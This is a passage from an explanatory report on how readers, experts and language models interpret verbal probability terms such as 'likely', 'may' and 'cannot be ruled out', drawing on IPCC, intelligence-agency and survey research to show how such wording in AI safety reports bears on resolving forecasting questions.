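Calibrated terms have become much more common in the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, the short documents that governments approve line by line. The summaries in the fourth assessment, published in 2007, averaged 4.3 terms per page. Those of the 2019 special reports on land and on the oceans and ice had about 11 per page.

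Most of the IPCC's calibrated terms now express confidence. Confidence terms made up between 79% and 99% of the calibrated terms in the summaries of three special reports from 2018 and 2019. In the 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, likelihood terms were 6.4% of the calibrated terms in the summary, and one chapter contained 71% of the likelihood terms in the chapters. Of the report's authors with experience in the physical science working group, 42% were on that chapter. Authors from the other groups often have no model output to turn into a probability.

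The summaries of these reports omit most weak findings. Low-certainty terms are fairly common in the chapters but rare in the summaries, and the summary on 1.5 °C contains no ratings of evidence and agreement. Authors have explained that space is scarce and that governments could reasonably ask why the panel is telling them things it doesn't know. The answer to a question about an IPCC finding may therefore depend on whether the question names the chapter or the summary as its source.

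IPCC reports also use "likely" in its everyday sense. Authors normally italicize calibrated terms, but a chapter of the land report has "will likely be necessary" in ordinary type, describing large shifts in land use, with no apparent probability attached. Another author has described noticing this use in drafts and replacing it with "it is expected that".

IPCC authors also disagree about what the terms mean. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey sent in 2018 to experts working on reports in the sixth assessment cycle. Of the 346 people who opened it, many skipped questions. Among physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance on confidence always or very frequently, compared with 50% to 53% of life scientists, social scientists and engineers. Only 16 physical scientists gave these ratings, so the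 exact gap is uncertain.

The researchers then presented seven of the nine combinations in the grid and asked for a confidence level for each, with the option to decline. Confidence rose with both ratings, slightly more with evidence than with agreement. For low evidence and low agreement, the guidance calls for reporting the ratings alone, but only 12% declined to give a confidence level, and most of the others assigned one.

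In their main test, Kause and colleagues asked participants what range of probabilities best represented "likely" and "very unlikely", each paired with high or medium confidence. They counted an answer as accurate if the whole range fell within the IPCC's published range for that term.

| Term and confidence level | Answers within the published range |
|---|---|
| "likely", high confidence | 50% |
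| "likely", medium confidence | 18% |
| "very unlikely", high confidence | 42% |
| "very unlikely", medium confidence | 20% |

This is a strict test, since someone who answered 60–90% for "likely" would fail it. But the confidence level should have made no difference, because "likely" means 66–100% at any confidence level. When confidence was medium, the experts, who were themselves writing the IPCC reports, gave wider ranges and moved both ends towards 50%. They apparently treated the weaker rating as a reason to lower the probability of a likely event and raise that of an unlikely one. ODNI's rule about separate sentences is meant to prevent this reading.

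### One measure or two?

The main criticism of the system is that the line between likelihood and confidence is unclear in practice. Some authors think both scales express how much they trust a finding, with likelihood for quantitative evidence and confidence for everything else, so "very likely" and "very high confidence" mean roughly the same thing. Others think likelihood is the result of a particular model or statistical analysis, while confidence is their own judgment of whether to believe that result.

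The interpretation changes what a sentence means. The 2019 report on the oceans and ice says that Arctic sea ice has "very likely" declined in every month since 1979. On the first interpretation, its authors are at least 90% sure of this. On the second, an analysis of the data gave a probability of at least 90%, and the authors' own view depends on how good they think the analysis is. Twelve authors and two members of the panel's leadership discussed the scales in interviews after work on the two special reports of 2019. Most favored the second interpretation, but they disagreed about whether a likelihood needs a confidence level beside it. One author's team had downgraded its glacier projections to "medium confidence" because the models were simple, and admitted that it had not done so consistently.

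Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that some of the IPCC's published likelihoods are frequencies of the sort used in classical statistics, while others are degrees of belief.

Critics from risk science object to the separation. On one common view, a probability is a degree of belief, so an author who rates her confidence in a finding is already giving it a probability and might as well state the number. The IPCC tried something similar in its 2005 guidance, which attached odds to the confidence levels, with "high confidence" meaning about 8 chances out of 10. The working groups then used the two numerical scales inconsistently, and the 2010 version removed the odds from confidence.

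A better defense of having two measures is that equal probabilities can rest on very different knowledge. Someone might give a 50% chance of heads to a coin she has tested a thousand times, and a 50% chance of victory to a boxer she has never heard of. Another toss would hardly affect her estimate for the coin, but one news story about an injury would change her estimate for the boxer. A reader deciding whether to wait for more evidence needs to know how easily the estimate could change. This seems a good reason to report both measures, but an author still has to work out how to combine a model's output with her doubts about the model.

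Some critics would replace the confidence scale with a five-level rating of scientific understanding. Others would tie confidence to the width of the probability range, so that the same evidence might support "more likely than not" with very high confidence but "very likely" with only medium confidence. The second proposal fits the nested scale well, because a wider range is more likely to be correct. But the authors surveyed by Kause and colleagues associated wider ranges with lower confidence.

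Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, propose a narrower reform for evidence on the effects of climate policies. They think confidence statements too often rest on expert judgment that nobody else could replicate. Authors would instead base these statements on systematic reviews, which follow a set procedure to find and appraise the studies on a question. Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 guidance, co-wrote the proposal.

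In interviews, most IPCC authors called the existing system reasonably effective and blamed many of its inconsistencies on lack of time. Some teams had added the calibrated terms only after writing most of the text. A clearer definition wouldn't help much with that, though better training and editing might.

### The seventh assessment

The IPCC left the guidance unchanged for its sixth assessment to keep the reports comparable, and it does not appear to have replaced it for the seventh. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), prepared for two workshops in Reading that February, still cites the 2010 guidance as the basis for confidence statements. Members of the workshops' steering committee wrote the material, and the panel has not endorsed it. They describe GRADE, the medical system for rating evidence, as complementary to the IPCC's approach, and say there is room for more detailed guidance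 on particular kinds of evidence. One of the workshops, on assessment methods, was also due to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen the panel's treatment of uncertainty.

Any formal change may be slow. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), governments meeting in March 2026 postponed a review of the panel's general principles and procedures to later sessions and could not agree on a timeline for the seventh assessment. The assessment's authors had already held their first joint meeting in December 2025.

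## Do the words carry the probabilities assigned to them?

Readers mostly agree on the order of the common estimative terms and on which ones mean more than an even chance. But the probabilities they assign to those terms often differ from the ones in a published scale, even when they can open the scale with one click. Of the several remedies researchers have tested, only printing the range beside the word in the sentence has helped much.

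### What people understand without a scale

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which the CIA declassified in the 1990s, reports Wark's survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. He listed 41 expressions without context and asked what chance out of 100 each conveyed, in steps of ten. Respondents could also answer that no number was suitable. He counted an expression as having a consensus if at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common one and fewer than 20% of respondents said no number was suitable. The policy officers received a shorter list, so the survey has no figures from them for some expressions.

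| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers' most common answer | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certainly | 90% | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| probably | 75% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| likely | 70% | 83% | – | – |
| unlikely | 20% | 80% | 20% | 79% |
| may | 50% | 73% | – | – |
| might | 50% | 66% | 50% | 59% |
| possibly | 50% | 53% | 50% | 51% |
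| serious possibility | 60% | 49% | 70% | 55% |

Both groups largely agreed on "probably", and their most common answers were close to the 75% that Kent had assigned to "probable". "May" only just reached a consensus, and its figure of 50% is less informative than it looks because Wark recorded the average when someone marked several adjacent numbers. Someone who thought the word covered everything from 10% to 90% was therefore recorded as answering 50%. Some of the agreement on "may" could be agreement that the word commits the writer to very little.

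The survey also supports Kent's complaint about "serious possibility", since only about half of each group came within 10 points of its most common answer. It gives less support to his use of "we believe" and "we estimate" as equivalents of "probable". The analysts reached no consensus on "believe", and at least a fifth of them rejected any number for "estimate". Both verbs did better in a full sentence, such as "We estimate" that something will not happen. "May well", which Kent wanted to forbid, did badly even in a full sentence. The most common answer for one such sentence was 70%, but only 43% of the analysts came within 10 points of it.

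Wark ran the survey informally and suspected that many people who disliked numerical definitions had not returned the questionnaire. His respondents also read and wrote these words for a living. A recent online quiz reached a wider, though still self-selected, group. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases and also compared phrases in pairs. Most were native English speakers, and the largest groups lived in the United Kingdom and the United States. Thimons (2026) calculated in *Tidy Tuesday* the median answer for each phrase and the range of the middle 80%. The last column below gives the official British range for comparison.

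| Phrase | Median | Middle 80% of answers | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| remote chance | 5% | 1–20% | up to about 5% |
| highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% | about 10–20% |
| unlikely | 20% | 5–30% | about 25–35% |
| may happen | 40% | 20–60% | no such term |
| realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% | about 40% to below 50% |
| likely | 75% | 60–85% | about 55–75% |
| probable | 75% | 60–85% | about 55–75% |
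| highly likely | 90% | 75–95% | about 80–90% |
| almost certain | 95% | 90–99% | about 95% and above |

The yardstick matches ordinary usage fairly well for "almost certain" and "highly likely", but "realistic possibility" was a poor choice. It had the widest spread of answers of all 19 phrases, and the median answer was above 50%, while the yardstick's range is below it. A British analyst who uses the phrase for a 45% chance will lead many readers to think the event is more likely than not. Respondents also treated "remote chance" and "highly unlikely" as nearly the same, so the quiz gives little support for separating them.

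"May happen", "might happen" and "could happen" all had medians of 40% and very similar spreads. When Kucharski asked people whether "could happen" or "might happen" conveyed the higher probability, they split almost evenly. A question writer who gives "may" and "could" different outcomes would rely on a distinction that readers don't make.

Respondents preferred round numbers. More than half of the estimates were multiples of ten, almost a third ended in five, and one person in five gave only rounded numbers. Some respondents also seem to have misread a phrase. In his notes on the data in *CAPphrase*, Kucharski gives the example of reading "highly unlikely" as "highly likely", and he removed the most extreme answers before his own analysis for this reason.

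### Does a published scale help?

Neither survey showed its respondents an official definition. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether providing one helps. They asked 223 people at the University of Illinois, a little over half of them students, to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants estimated the probability its authors had in mind, along with the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant. One group saw only the words, while another saw the IPCC's table first and could reopen it at any time.

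The table helped a little. Participants passed only if their whole range fell inside the IPCC's, the same strict test that Kause and colleagues later applied to IPCC authors. For "likely", 8% of participants passed without the table and 16% with it. For "very likely", the figures were 3% and 6%. About half of the ranges for "very unlikely" did not overlap with the IPCC's 0–10%, with or without the table.

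Some of the sentences were also hard to follow. The researchers had made several by replacing "likely" with "unlikely" and adding a negative, so participants had to work out what it meant for cyclones to be "unlikely" not to become more intense. Someone who lost track of the negatives could easily give a number at the wrong end of the scale. This confusion would not explain the results for "very likely", which appeared in straightforward sentences about heat waves and temperatures.

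In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, the same group (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) gave eight IPCC sentences to 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and collected almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people took the terms to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the sentence itself included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", 40% of answers were consistent with the IPCC's definitions. When participants instead had a link to the table, 27% were consistent, and participants opened the link only about one time in eight.

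Budescu (2016) adds in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that printing the range made the terms easier to tell apart and brought their meanings closer across languages. Consistency across languages matters because governments read the IPCC's reports in translation. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers departed much further from the IPCC's ranges than British readers did, and also varied more among themselves.

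Still, 40% is a low score for people who had the answer in front of them. Part of the reason seems to be that their answers also reflected their own views. Across these experiments, people's answers correlated with their politics and their beliefs about climate change. A participant who doubts that heat waves will become more frequent may enter a low number for "very likely" because he disagrees with the IPCC, even though the researchers asked only what the IPCC meant. A forecaster with strong views about AI could misread a safety report in the same way.

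### Scales built from readers' own usage

If readers won't adopt the official ranges, an organization could set ranges that match how readers already interpret the terms. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built such scales in two ways. In the simpler method, they collected people's best estimates of the probability meant by two neighboring terms, such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and put the boundary at the number given equally often for both. In the other, they asked people how well each probability fit a term, from not at all to perfectly, and put the boundary where the two terms fit equally well on average.

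For climate science, they used the answers of about 340 Americans from the international study to set the boundaries.

| Term | IPCC | Best estimates | How well each number fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| very likely | above 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| likely | above 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| unlikely | below 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

They then tested the scales on British and Australian readers, whose answers had not been used to set the boundaries. Between 41% and 50% of these readers' best estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 25% to 27% for the IPCC's ranges, even though the readers had access to the IPCC's table.

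The new scales clearly improve agreement, but both allow "likely" to describe an event with less than a 50% chance of happening. Few climate scientists would accept that, and a resolver who adopted either scale could no longer treat "likely" as more than 50%. The boundaries may partly result from the climate sentences and from having only four terms to cover the whole range. In Kucharski's quiz, which had no climate sentences, nine people in ten put "likely" at 60% or higher.

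The results for intelligence analysts are more encouraging, although the samples were small. Ho and colleagues built a scale from the answers of 34 Canadian analysts and tested it on 27 British ones. When the scale was built from ratings of how well each number fits a term, 79% of the British analysts' judgments fell within its ranges, compared with 53% for the official American scale and 56% for the British scale then in use. For most terms, the British analysts' usage was closer to the American scale than to the British one.

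The Canadian analysts also made almost no distinction between "very likely" and "almost certainly". The probabilities that best fitted these terms averaged 83% and 84%, although the official American scale puts them in separate bands. Respondents to the online quiz separated "highly likely" from "almost certain" by only five points. If an agency moves from "very likely" to "almost certain" between two reports, it may have made a real change that many of its readers won't notice.

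### Printing the number

In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the American intelligence scale in four formats. They showed 924 people, just over half of them Australian, eight sentences from published US intelligence reports. One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the full table, a third could hover over the term to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the term. As in the climate experiments, everyone gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability the authors meant.

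The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if someone thought "very unlikely" meant 1–15%, their range shares 10 percentage points with the official range of 5–20%. Together the two ranges span 19 points, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
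| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range shown on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link opened it, and those who did used it for only two of the eight sentences on average. The hovering format had a similar problem. When the researchers excluded everyone who had ignored the link or the hovering feature, the overlap rose to 44% and 49%, still well below the overlap for the brackets.

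People did much better here than in the climate experiments, even when they saw only the words. The American ranges don't overlap, and "very likely" starts at 80% instead of 90%, both of which should make the scale easier to guess. People may also have had fewer strong opinions about the intelligence sentences. They still consistently took the moderate terms to be stronger than the directive intends. Without any context, their average for "likely" was 75% and for "unlikely" 22%, while the middles of the official ranges are 67.5% and 32.5%. For the terms at the two ends of the scale, they erred in the other direction and gave answers too close to 50%.

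People also disagreed more about negative terms. The standard deviation of their best estimates, a measure of spread, was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues suggest that a positive term draws attention to reasons why an event will happen, while a negative term points to the event's absence without describing that absence, and that people get less practice at judging events that don't occur. The disagreement is awkward for safety reports, because many of their important findings are about things the writers hope are unlikely.

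People who object that printed numbers look too exact may come to accept them with use. From 2004 to 2011, Alan Barnes had his Canadian intelligence unit add a number out of ten to its verbal judgments, for example putting "1/10" after "very unlikely". His analysts resisted at first, particularly over percentages. He reports that they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgments behind them.

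### Language models as readers

Some forecasting questions already have a program as their resolver, and a language model can read a long safety report much faster than a person can. On isolated words, recent models do about as well as people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, published in August, gave eleven terms to 19 models:

- Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5
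- OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, several smaller versions of these, and the open model GPT-OSS-20B
- Google's Gemma 4 in two sizes
- small open models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba

The researchers asked each model ten times for the probability that each word conveys, and compared the averages with human norms pooled from 20 older studies. On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people, but gave slightly higher numbers for nearly every term except "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The models also disagreed most about this word, as people do. The human norms date from 1990, so part of the gap could come from changes in how people use the words.

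Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used likelihood words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a suitable word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word conveyed. On average, the second number differed from the first by 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 27 for GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in its family. GPT-5.4 nano would have done better by answering "50" every time, which would have given an average difference of 25 points.

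Asking a model to explain its answer is a natural safeguard for a resolver because it lets other people check the reasoning. In this experiment, explanations usually made each model more consistent with itself but increased the differences between models. They also occasionally caused strange errors, including two that a person reading the explanations would have caught: GPT-5.4 nano once gave "impossible" a 90% chance, and GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a 1% chance because it had estimated how often the prompt's wording would occur in ordinary text.

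A more serious problem appears when the word is part of a claim. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked models how certain a speaker was about a statement. Seven of the ten models tested in July 2024 interpreted the terms much as people do. But the models gave the same term a higher number when they believed the statement than when they thought it was false, and this effect was much larger than in people. A resolver has to set aside its own opinion of a claim and report what the source said. A model that doubts AI can help novices make weapons might read "likely" in a safety report as weaker than intended. Those models are now old, and the experiment with newer models doesn't show whether the bias has gone away, because it used words without statements.

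Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to hedge their answers to test questions, then converted the hedges to numbers using a table of human ratings. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, the numbers predicted better than chance whether an answer was right, and for GPT-4o on school mathematics they did worse than chance. Both models are well behind the current ones, but the result is a reason not to assume that "likely" in a model's own summary means the probability a person would assign to it.

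### How accurate are the forecasts?

An analyst can use "likely" exactly as the scale defines it and still be wrong about the world. A single outcome rarely shows this, because an event with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. The usual check is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. An invented agency that made 500 forecasts might have this record:

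| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| 30% | 100 | 21 | 21% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 70% | 100 | 81 | 81% |
| 90% | 100 | 97 | 97% |

With perfect calibration, the first and last columns would match. This agency is underconfident, since its forecasts are too close to 50% in every row but the middle one. Its readers could correct for this by treating a stated 70% as roughly 80%.

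Useful forecasts need discrimination as well as calibration, so they should give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. About half of the 500 events happened, so an agency that gave every event a 51% chance would have been almost perfectly calibrated without showing which events were more likely. The invented agency's actual forecasts discriminate well.

Real intelligence analysts have shown much the same pattern. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. Both calibration and discrimination were very good, and most of the remaining error came from underconfidence. Still, the analysts gave 29.5% of the forecasts a probability of exactly 0 or 1, as Ho and colleagues note, so they were not timid in general. This is good evidence that careful experts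 can attach meaningful probabilities to political events, but weaker evidence about AI risk, where the events are rarer and experts get much less feedback on their judgments.

The check was possible because the forecasts had numbers. Verbal forecasts are harder to fault, especially when their ranges are wide. Suppose the invented agency had written "likely" instead of 70%. The events happened 81% of the time, which is well within the IPCC's range for "likely" but just above the 55–80% in Directive 203. With 100 forecasts, a one-point difference could easily be luck, so nobody could tell whether the agency had used the word as the directive defines it. If the agency had written "may", with no published range, nobody could have checked its forecasts at all.

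### What rounding costs

Replacing a number with a word also loses information, and the Brier score can measure the loss. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster states r, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (p − r)². The first term comes from chance, so no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for stating a probability other than p.

An analyst whose correct estimate is 79% would write "likely" under Directive 203. A reader who converts the word back to the middle of its range gets 67.5%, and the penalty is (0.79 − 0.675)², or about 0.013. If the analyst's estimates are spread evenly across the range, the average penalty is the squared width of the range divided by 12, or about 0.005. The unavoidable part of the score is about 0.21, so rounding adds little to it.

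*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into bands like those of common verbal scales, including the one recommended to American analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the result did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or one scoring rule. The forecasters could evidently make some finer distinctions than the words allow. This is evidence that a number such as 72% is not always false precision, though it doesn't show that every analyst can tell 72% from 70%.

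Misreading a word can add much more error than rounding. The IPCC's "likely" covers 66–100%, and if the true probabilities were spread evenly across that range, the average penalty for using its middle would be about 0.01. Wintle and colleagues report that in one of Budescu's experiments, people's average best estimate for "likely" was 54%, only ten points above their average for "unlikely". The average penalty for using 54% would be about 0.09, roughly ten times as large. For an organization that insists on words, getting readers to apply the published range is therefore more urgent than adding terms to the scale.

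The Brier score understates how much vague likelihood terms matter for rare disasters. In Directive 203, "almost no chance" covers 1–5%. Mistaking a 1% risk for a 5% one barely changes the score, but it makes the estimate of expected deaths five times as high.

### Where readers agree

People agree most on the meaning of "almost certain" and of phrases for an even chance. They also agree fairly well that "likely" and "probable" mean about 70% or 75%, and few put them below 60% when the words stand alone. These words are usually enough to resolve a question about whether a source considers an event more likely than not, even if the source has no published scale.

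Readers agree less about how improbable "unlikely" is, and they don't consistently separate neighboring terms near the ends of a scale. Interpretations vary most for terms in the middle that suggest a probability without clearly leaning high or low, such as "possible", "may", "might" and "realistic possibility". A published range can fix the meaning of these words for a resolver who looks it up, but forecasters who don't will still use their own meanings, so the question itself should include the range.

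## What do "may" and "cannot be ruled out" assert?

The American, British and IPCC likelihood scales have no entry for "may", "possible" or "cannot be ruled out", but experts often use these phrases. Juanchich and Sirota note in *How much will the sea level rise?* that "possible" is common in IPCC reports. A European Commission presentation (2011) lists "could" and "cannot be excluded" among the uncertainty terms in a review of 100 opinions by EU scientific committees. A resolver who finds one of these phrases in a safety report has no probability range to look up and must work out what the author has committed to.

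### Kent's rule for "possible"

Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" only for events whose odds they couldn't estimate. He gave the example of a race between ten horses, one of which has three legs. Any of them could possibly win, but the odds against the three-legged horse are overwhelming, and an analyst who knows that should say so. In intelligence work, the evidence often doesn't support any odds, and the analyst knows only that an event is neither certain nor impossible. Kent advised analysts to call such an event "possible" and say no more. Readers would then know that the event was worth planning for, even though nobody could estimate its probability. He added that readers might miss this if analysts also used the word for trivial matters.

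Kent's ban on adjectives preserves this signal, because "serious possibility" and "barely possible" both hint at odds. He applied the whole rule to the synonyms "conceivable", "could", "may", "might" and "perhaps". He also objected to doubled hedges such as "it may be possible for" and would presumably have disliked "could potentially".

Under the rule, "the model may provide uplift to novices" fairly clearly means that the developer considers uplift neither certain nor impossible, without giving odds. Questions about whether the developer will report that the model provides uplift, or will put the probability of uplift at 20% or more, therefore resolve no. The rule also applies to "may provide significant uplift", because "significant" describes the size of the uplift, not how likely it is.

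But an AI developer has no particular reason to follow a rule that Kent could not get his own colleagues to adopt. Kent acknowledged that many people use "possible" for low odds, somewhere below 40%, 30% or 20%. He also pointed out that "could" sometimes describes a capability. An analyst who wrote that the Soviets "could develop" a radar might mean that they were able to, without having any evidence that they were doing so. "The model could provide uplift" might likewise mean that the model is able to help a novice, which would be a positive finding. "May" can be similarly ambiguous. A medicine that "may cause drowsiness" does cause it in some patients, and a model that "may provide uplift to novices" might have helped some of the novices in a test.

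The rule also assumes that the author tried to estimate the odds and couldn't. Kent complained that analysts often dodged estimates that were difficult but not impossible by using expressions that spared them the responsibility. A resolver can't tell from a sentence with a plain "may" whether the author was unable or reluctant to estimate the odds.

American intelligence agencies later published definitions close to Kent's. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007), the public part of an estimate of Iran's nuclear program, uses "might" and "may" when analysts cannot assess the likelihood, generally because information is missing or fragmentary. It uses "we cannot rule out" for an unlikely or remote event with consequences serious enough to mention. The estimate's chart of likelihood terms includes none of these terms, but the definition of "we cannot rule out" places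 the probability below 50%.

The estimate uses "cannot rule out" as it defines the phrase. The phrase describes the chance that Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon, or enough material for one, from abroad, and it comes just after a judgment with "moderate-to-high confidence" that Iran had not obtained enough material. The estimate's use of "may" is less consistent. It says that Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015, then mentions "the possibility that this capability may not be attained until after 2015". The first judgment implies that the chance of a later date is below 50%, so "may" cannot mean here that the likelihood was impossible to assess.

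### Three readings of "may"

If the source does not define "may", a resolver can read it in at least three ways. The weakest reading is that the outcome is consistent with what the author knows. On this reading, "the model may provide uplift" and "the model may provide no uplift" are both true of a model that nobody has tested.

A stronger reading is that the probability exceeds some unstated minimum. People seldom mention outcomes they consider extremely unlikely, so a developer who mentions uplift has probably given it some weight. The minimum probably depends on the stakes. A chemist might write that a mixture "may explode" when the chance is one in a thousand, but wouldn't write that it "may stain" unless the chance were much higher.

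"May" can also be a warning. A label saying that a medicine may cause drowsiness is meant to stop patients from driving, however often drowsiness occurs. Readers may still infer a frequency from the warning. In *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, Filkukova and Teigen ran five experiments on statements about products such as cosmetics and drugs. When told that harmful side effects "can" happen, participants judged them to be more frequent than the intended benefits.

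Suppose a developer writes only that its model "may provide uplift". The three readings give these answers to three possible forecasting questions:

| Reading of "may" | Will the developer report that the model provides uplift? | Will it put the probability of uplift at 10% or more? | Will it warn of uplift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with what is known | no | no | no |
| Probability above an unstated minimum | no | can't tell | can't tell |
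| Warning | no | no | yes |

The first question resolves no on every reading, because none of them amounts to claiming that the model provides uplift. A resolver who says yes is relying on something else, such as the capability sense of "could" or a guess about the test results behind the wording. The choice of reading matters more when a question asks about a probability or uses a weaker verb such as "warn", "suggest" or "indicate".

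### What speakers mean and what listeners hear

When researchers ask people to translate these words into numbers, the answers tend to fall near the middle of the scale. Wark's analysts, for example, most often gave 50% for "may". The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen, Marie Juanchich and their colleagues have instead asked which outcomes people would describe as possible.

Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, showed 50 people bar charts of product tests. In one, laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, most of them near the middle of that range. Participants then completed the sentence "It is possible that the battery will last … hours". Across three scenarios, 73% to 77% of them chose the highest value on the chart, which only 5% to 10% of cases reach in charts of this kind. Most of them also added "up to". In a separate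 test, 43 Norwegian students read that it was "possible" that a battery would last three hours, and on average put the probability at 52.6%. Speakers therefore used "possible" for outcomes much rarer than the roughly even chance that listeners took it to mean.

Other verbs show the same pattern. In *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013), people describing battery life typically used "will" for 1.5 or 2.5 hours and "can" for 3.5. *It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle, 2018) extended the result to "could" and "may" through five experiments on climate forecasts, in English and Norwegian. Participants used these words for the highest values in a set of projections, yet believed that outcomes described with "can" had a substantial chance of happening.

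The mismatch can occur within one person. In the sea-level study by Juanchich and Sirota, participants called a 45 cm rise "possible" when it occurred in 10% of the projections, then estimated its chance at 50%. Their beliefs about climate change did not predict whether they chose extreme values.

The preference for extremes is specific to certain words, not a general habit. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes*, let 114 British residents choose both the probability phrase and the outcome. Only 15% of the usable statements were about extreme values, and most were about the most common value. The audience also affects which value people mention. In an earlier experiment they describe, people told a prospective landlord the highest rent a flat might bring, but a prospective tenant the lowest.

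Uplift is a quantity, like battery life, so the same confusion could affect a safety report. A developer that writes that a model "may make novices five times as likely to succeed" could be describing the top of its range of estimates. A resolver who took "may" to mean 50% would then assign a 50% probability to the developer's worst case.

Phrases also differ in direction, drawing attention either to an event or to its absence. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues reported eight experiments with 4,150 participants. One compared "it is unlikely" with "there is a small possibility" among 481 UK residents.

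| | "unlikely" | "a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 24% | 19% |
| Chose a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the speaker disagreed with other scientists | 48% | 22% |

"Unlikely" conveyed a slightly higher probability but made people think of reasons the event would not happen. A developer could therefore use the same test results to write either "uplift is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility of uplift", and the second would sound more worrying. If a question depends on whether a report will "raise the possibility of uplift", the developer's choice of wording may decide the outcome. "May" seems to make people think of reasons the event would happen, as "a small possibility" does. "Cannot be ruled out" probably does too, despite its negative form, but the experiment did not test that phrase.

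### "Cannot be ruled out" as a test result

The 2007 Iran estimate used "cannot rule out" for events judged improbable. In a safety report, the phrase may instead mean that a test failed to exclude something. Suppose a developer runs a test meant to show that a model gives novices no meaningful uplift. The developer says that uplift has been ruled out if the model passes, and that it cannot be ruled out if the model fails. To turn a failed test into a probability, a reader needs to know the prior probability of uplift and how often the test clears a harmless model.

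In an invented set of 1,000 models, 100 give meaningful uplift. A sharp test and a blunt test each wrongly clear 5 of these and fail to clear the other 95. The sharp test also clears 810 of the 900 harmless models and fails to clear 90, so 95 of its 185 uncleared models give uplift, or 51%. The blunt test clears only 180 of the harmless models and fails to clear 720, so 95 of its 815 uncleared models give uplift, or 12%.

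Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the result for other priors. If p is the prior and f is the share of harmless models that the test fails to clear, the probability of uplift after the test fails to clear a model is 0.95p / [0.95p + (1 − p)f]. The value of f is 0.1 for the sharp test and 0.8 for the blunt one.

| Probability of uplift before the test | After the sharp test fails to clear the model | After the blunt test fails to clear the model |
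|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 2% |
| 10% | 51% | 12% |
| 50% | 90% | 54% |

The developer could write "uplift cannot be ruled out" in all six cases, although the probability of uplift ranges from 2% to 90%. The test result raises that probability in every case, because both tests clear harmless models more often than dangerous ones, but the increase is very small with the blunt test. A developer that ran no test could truthfully write the same sentence, and it would then be no evidence of uplift.

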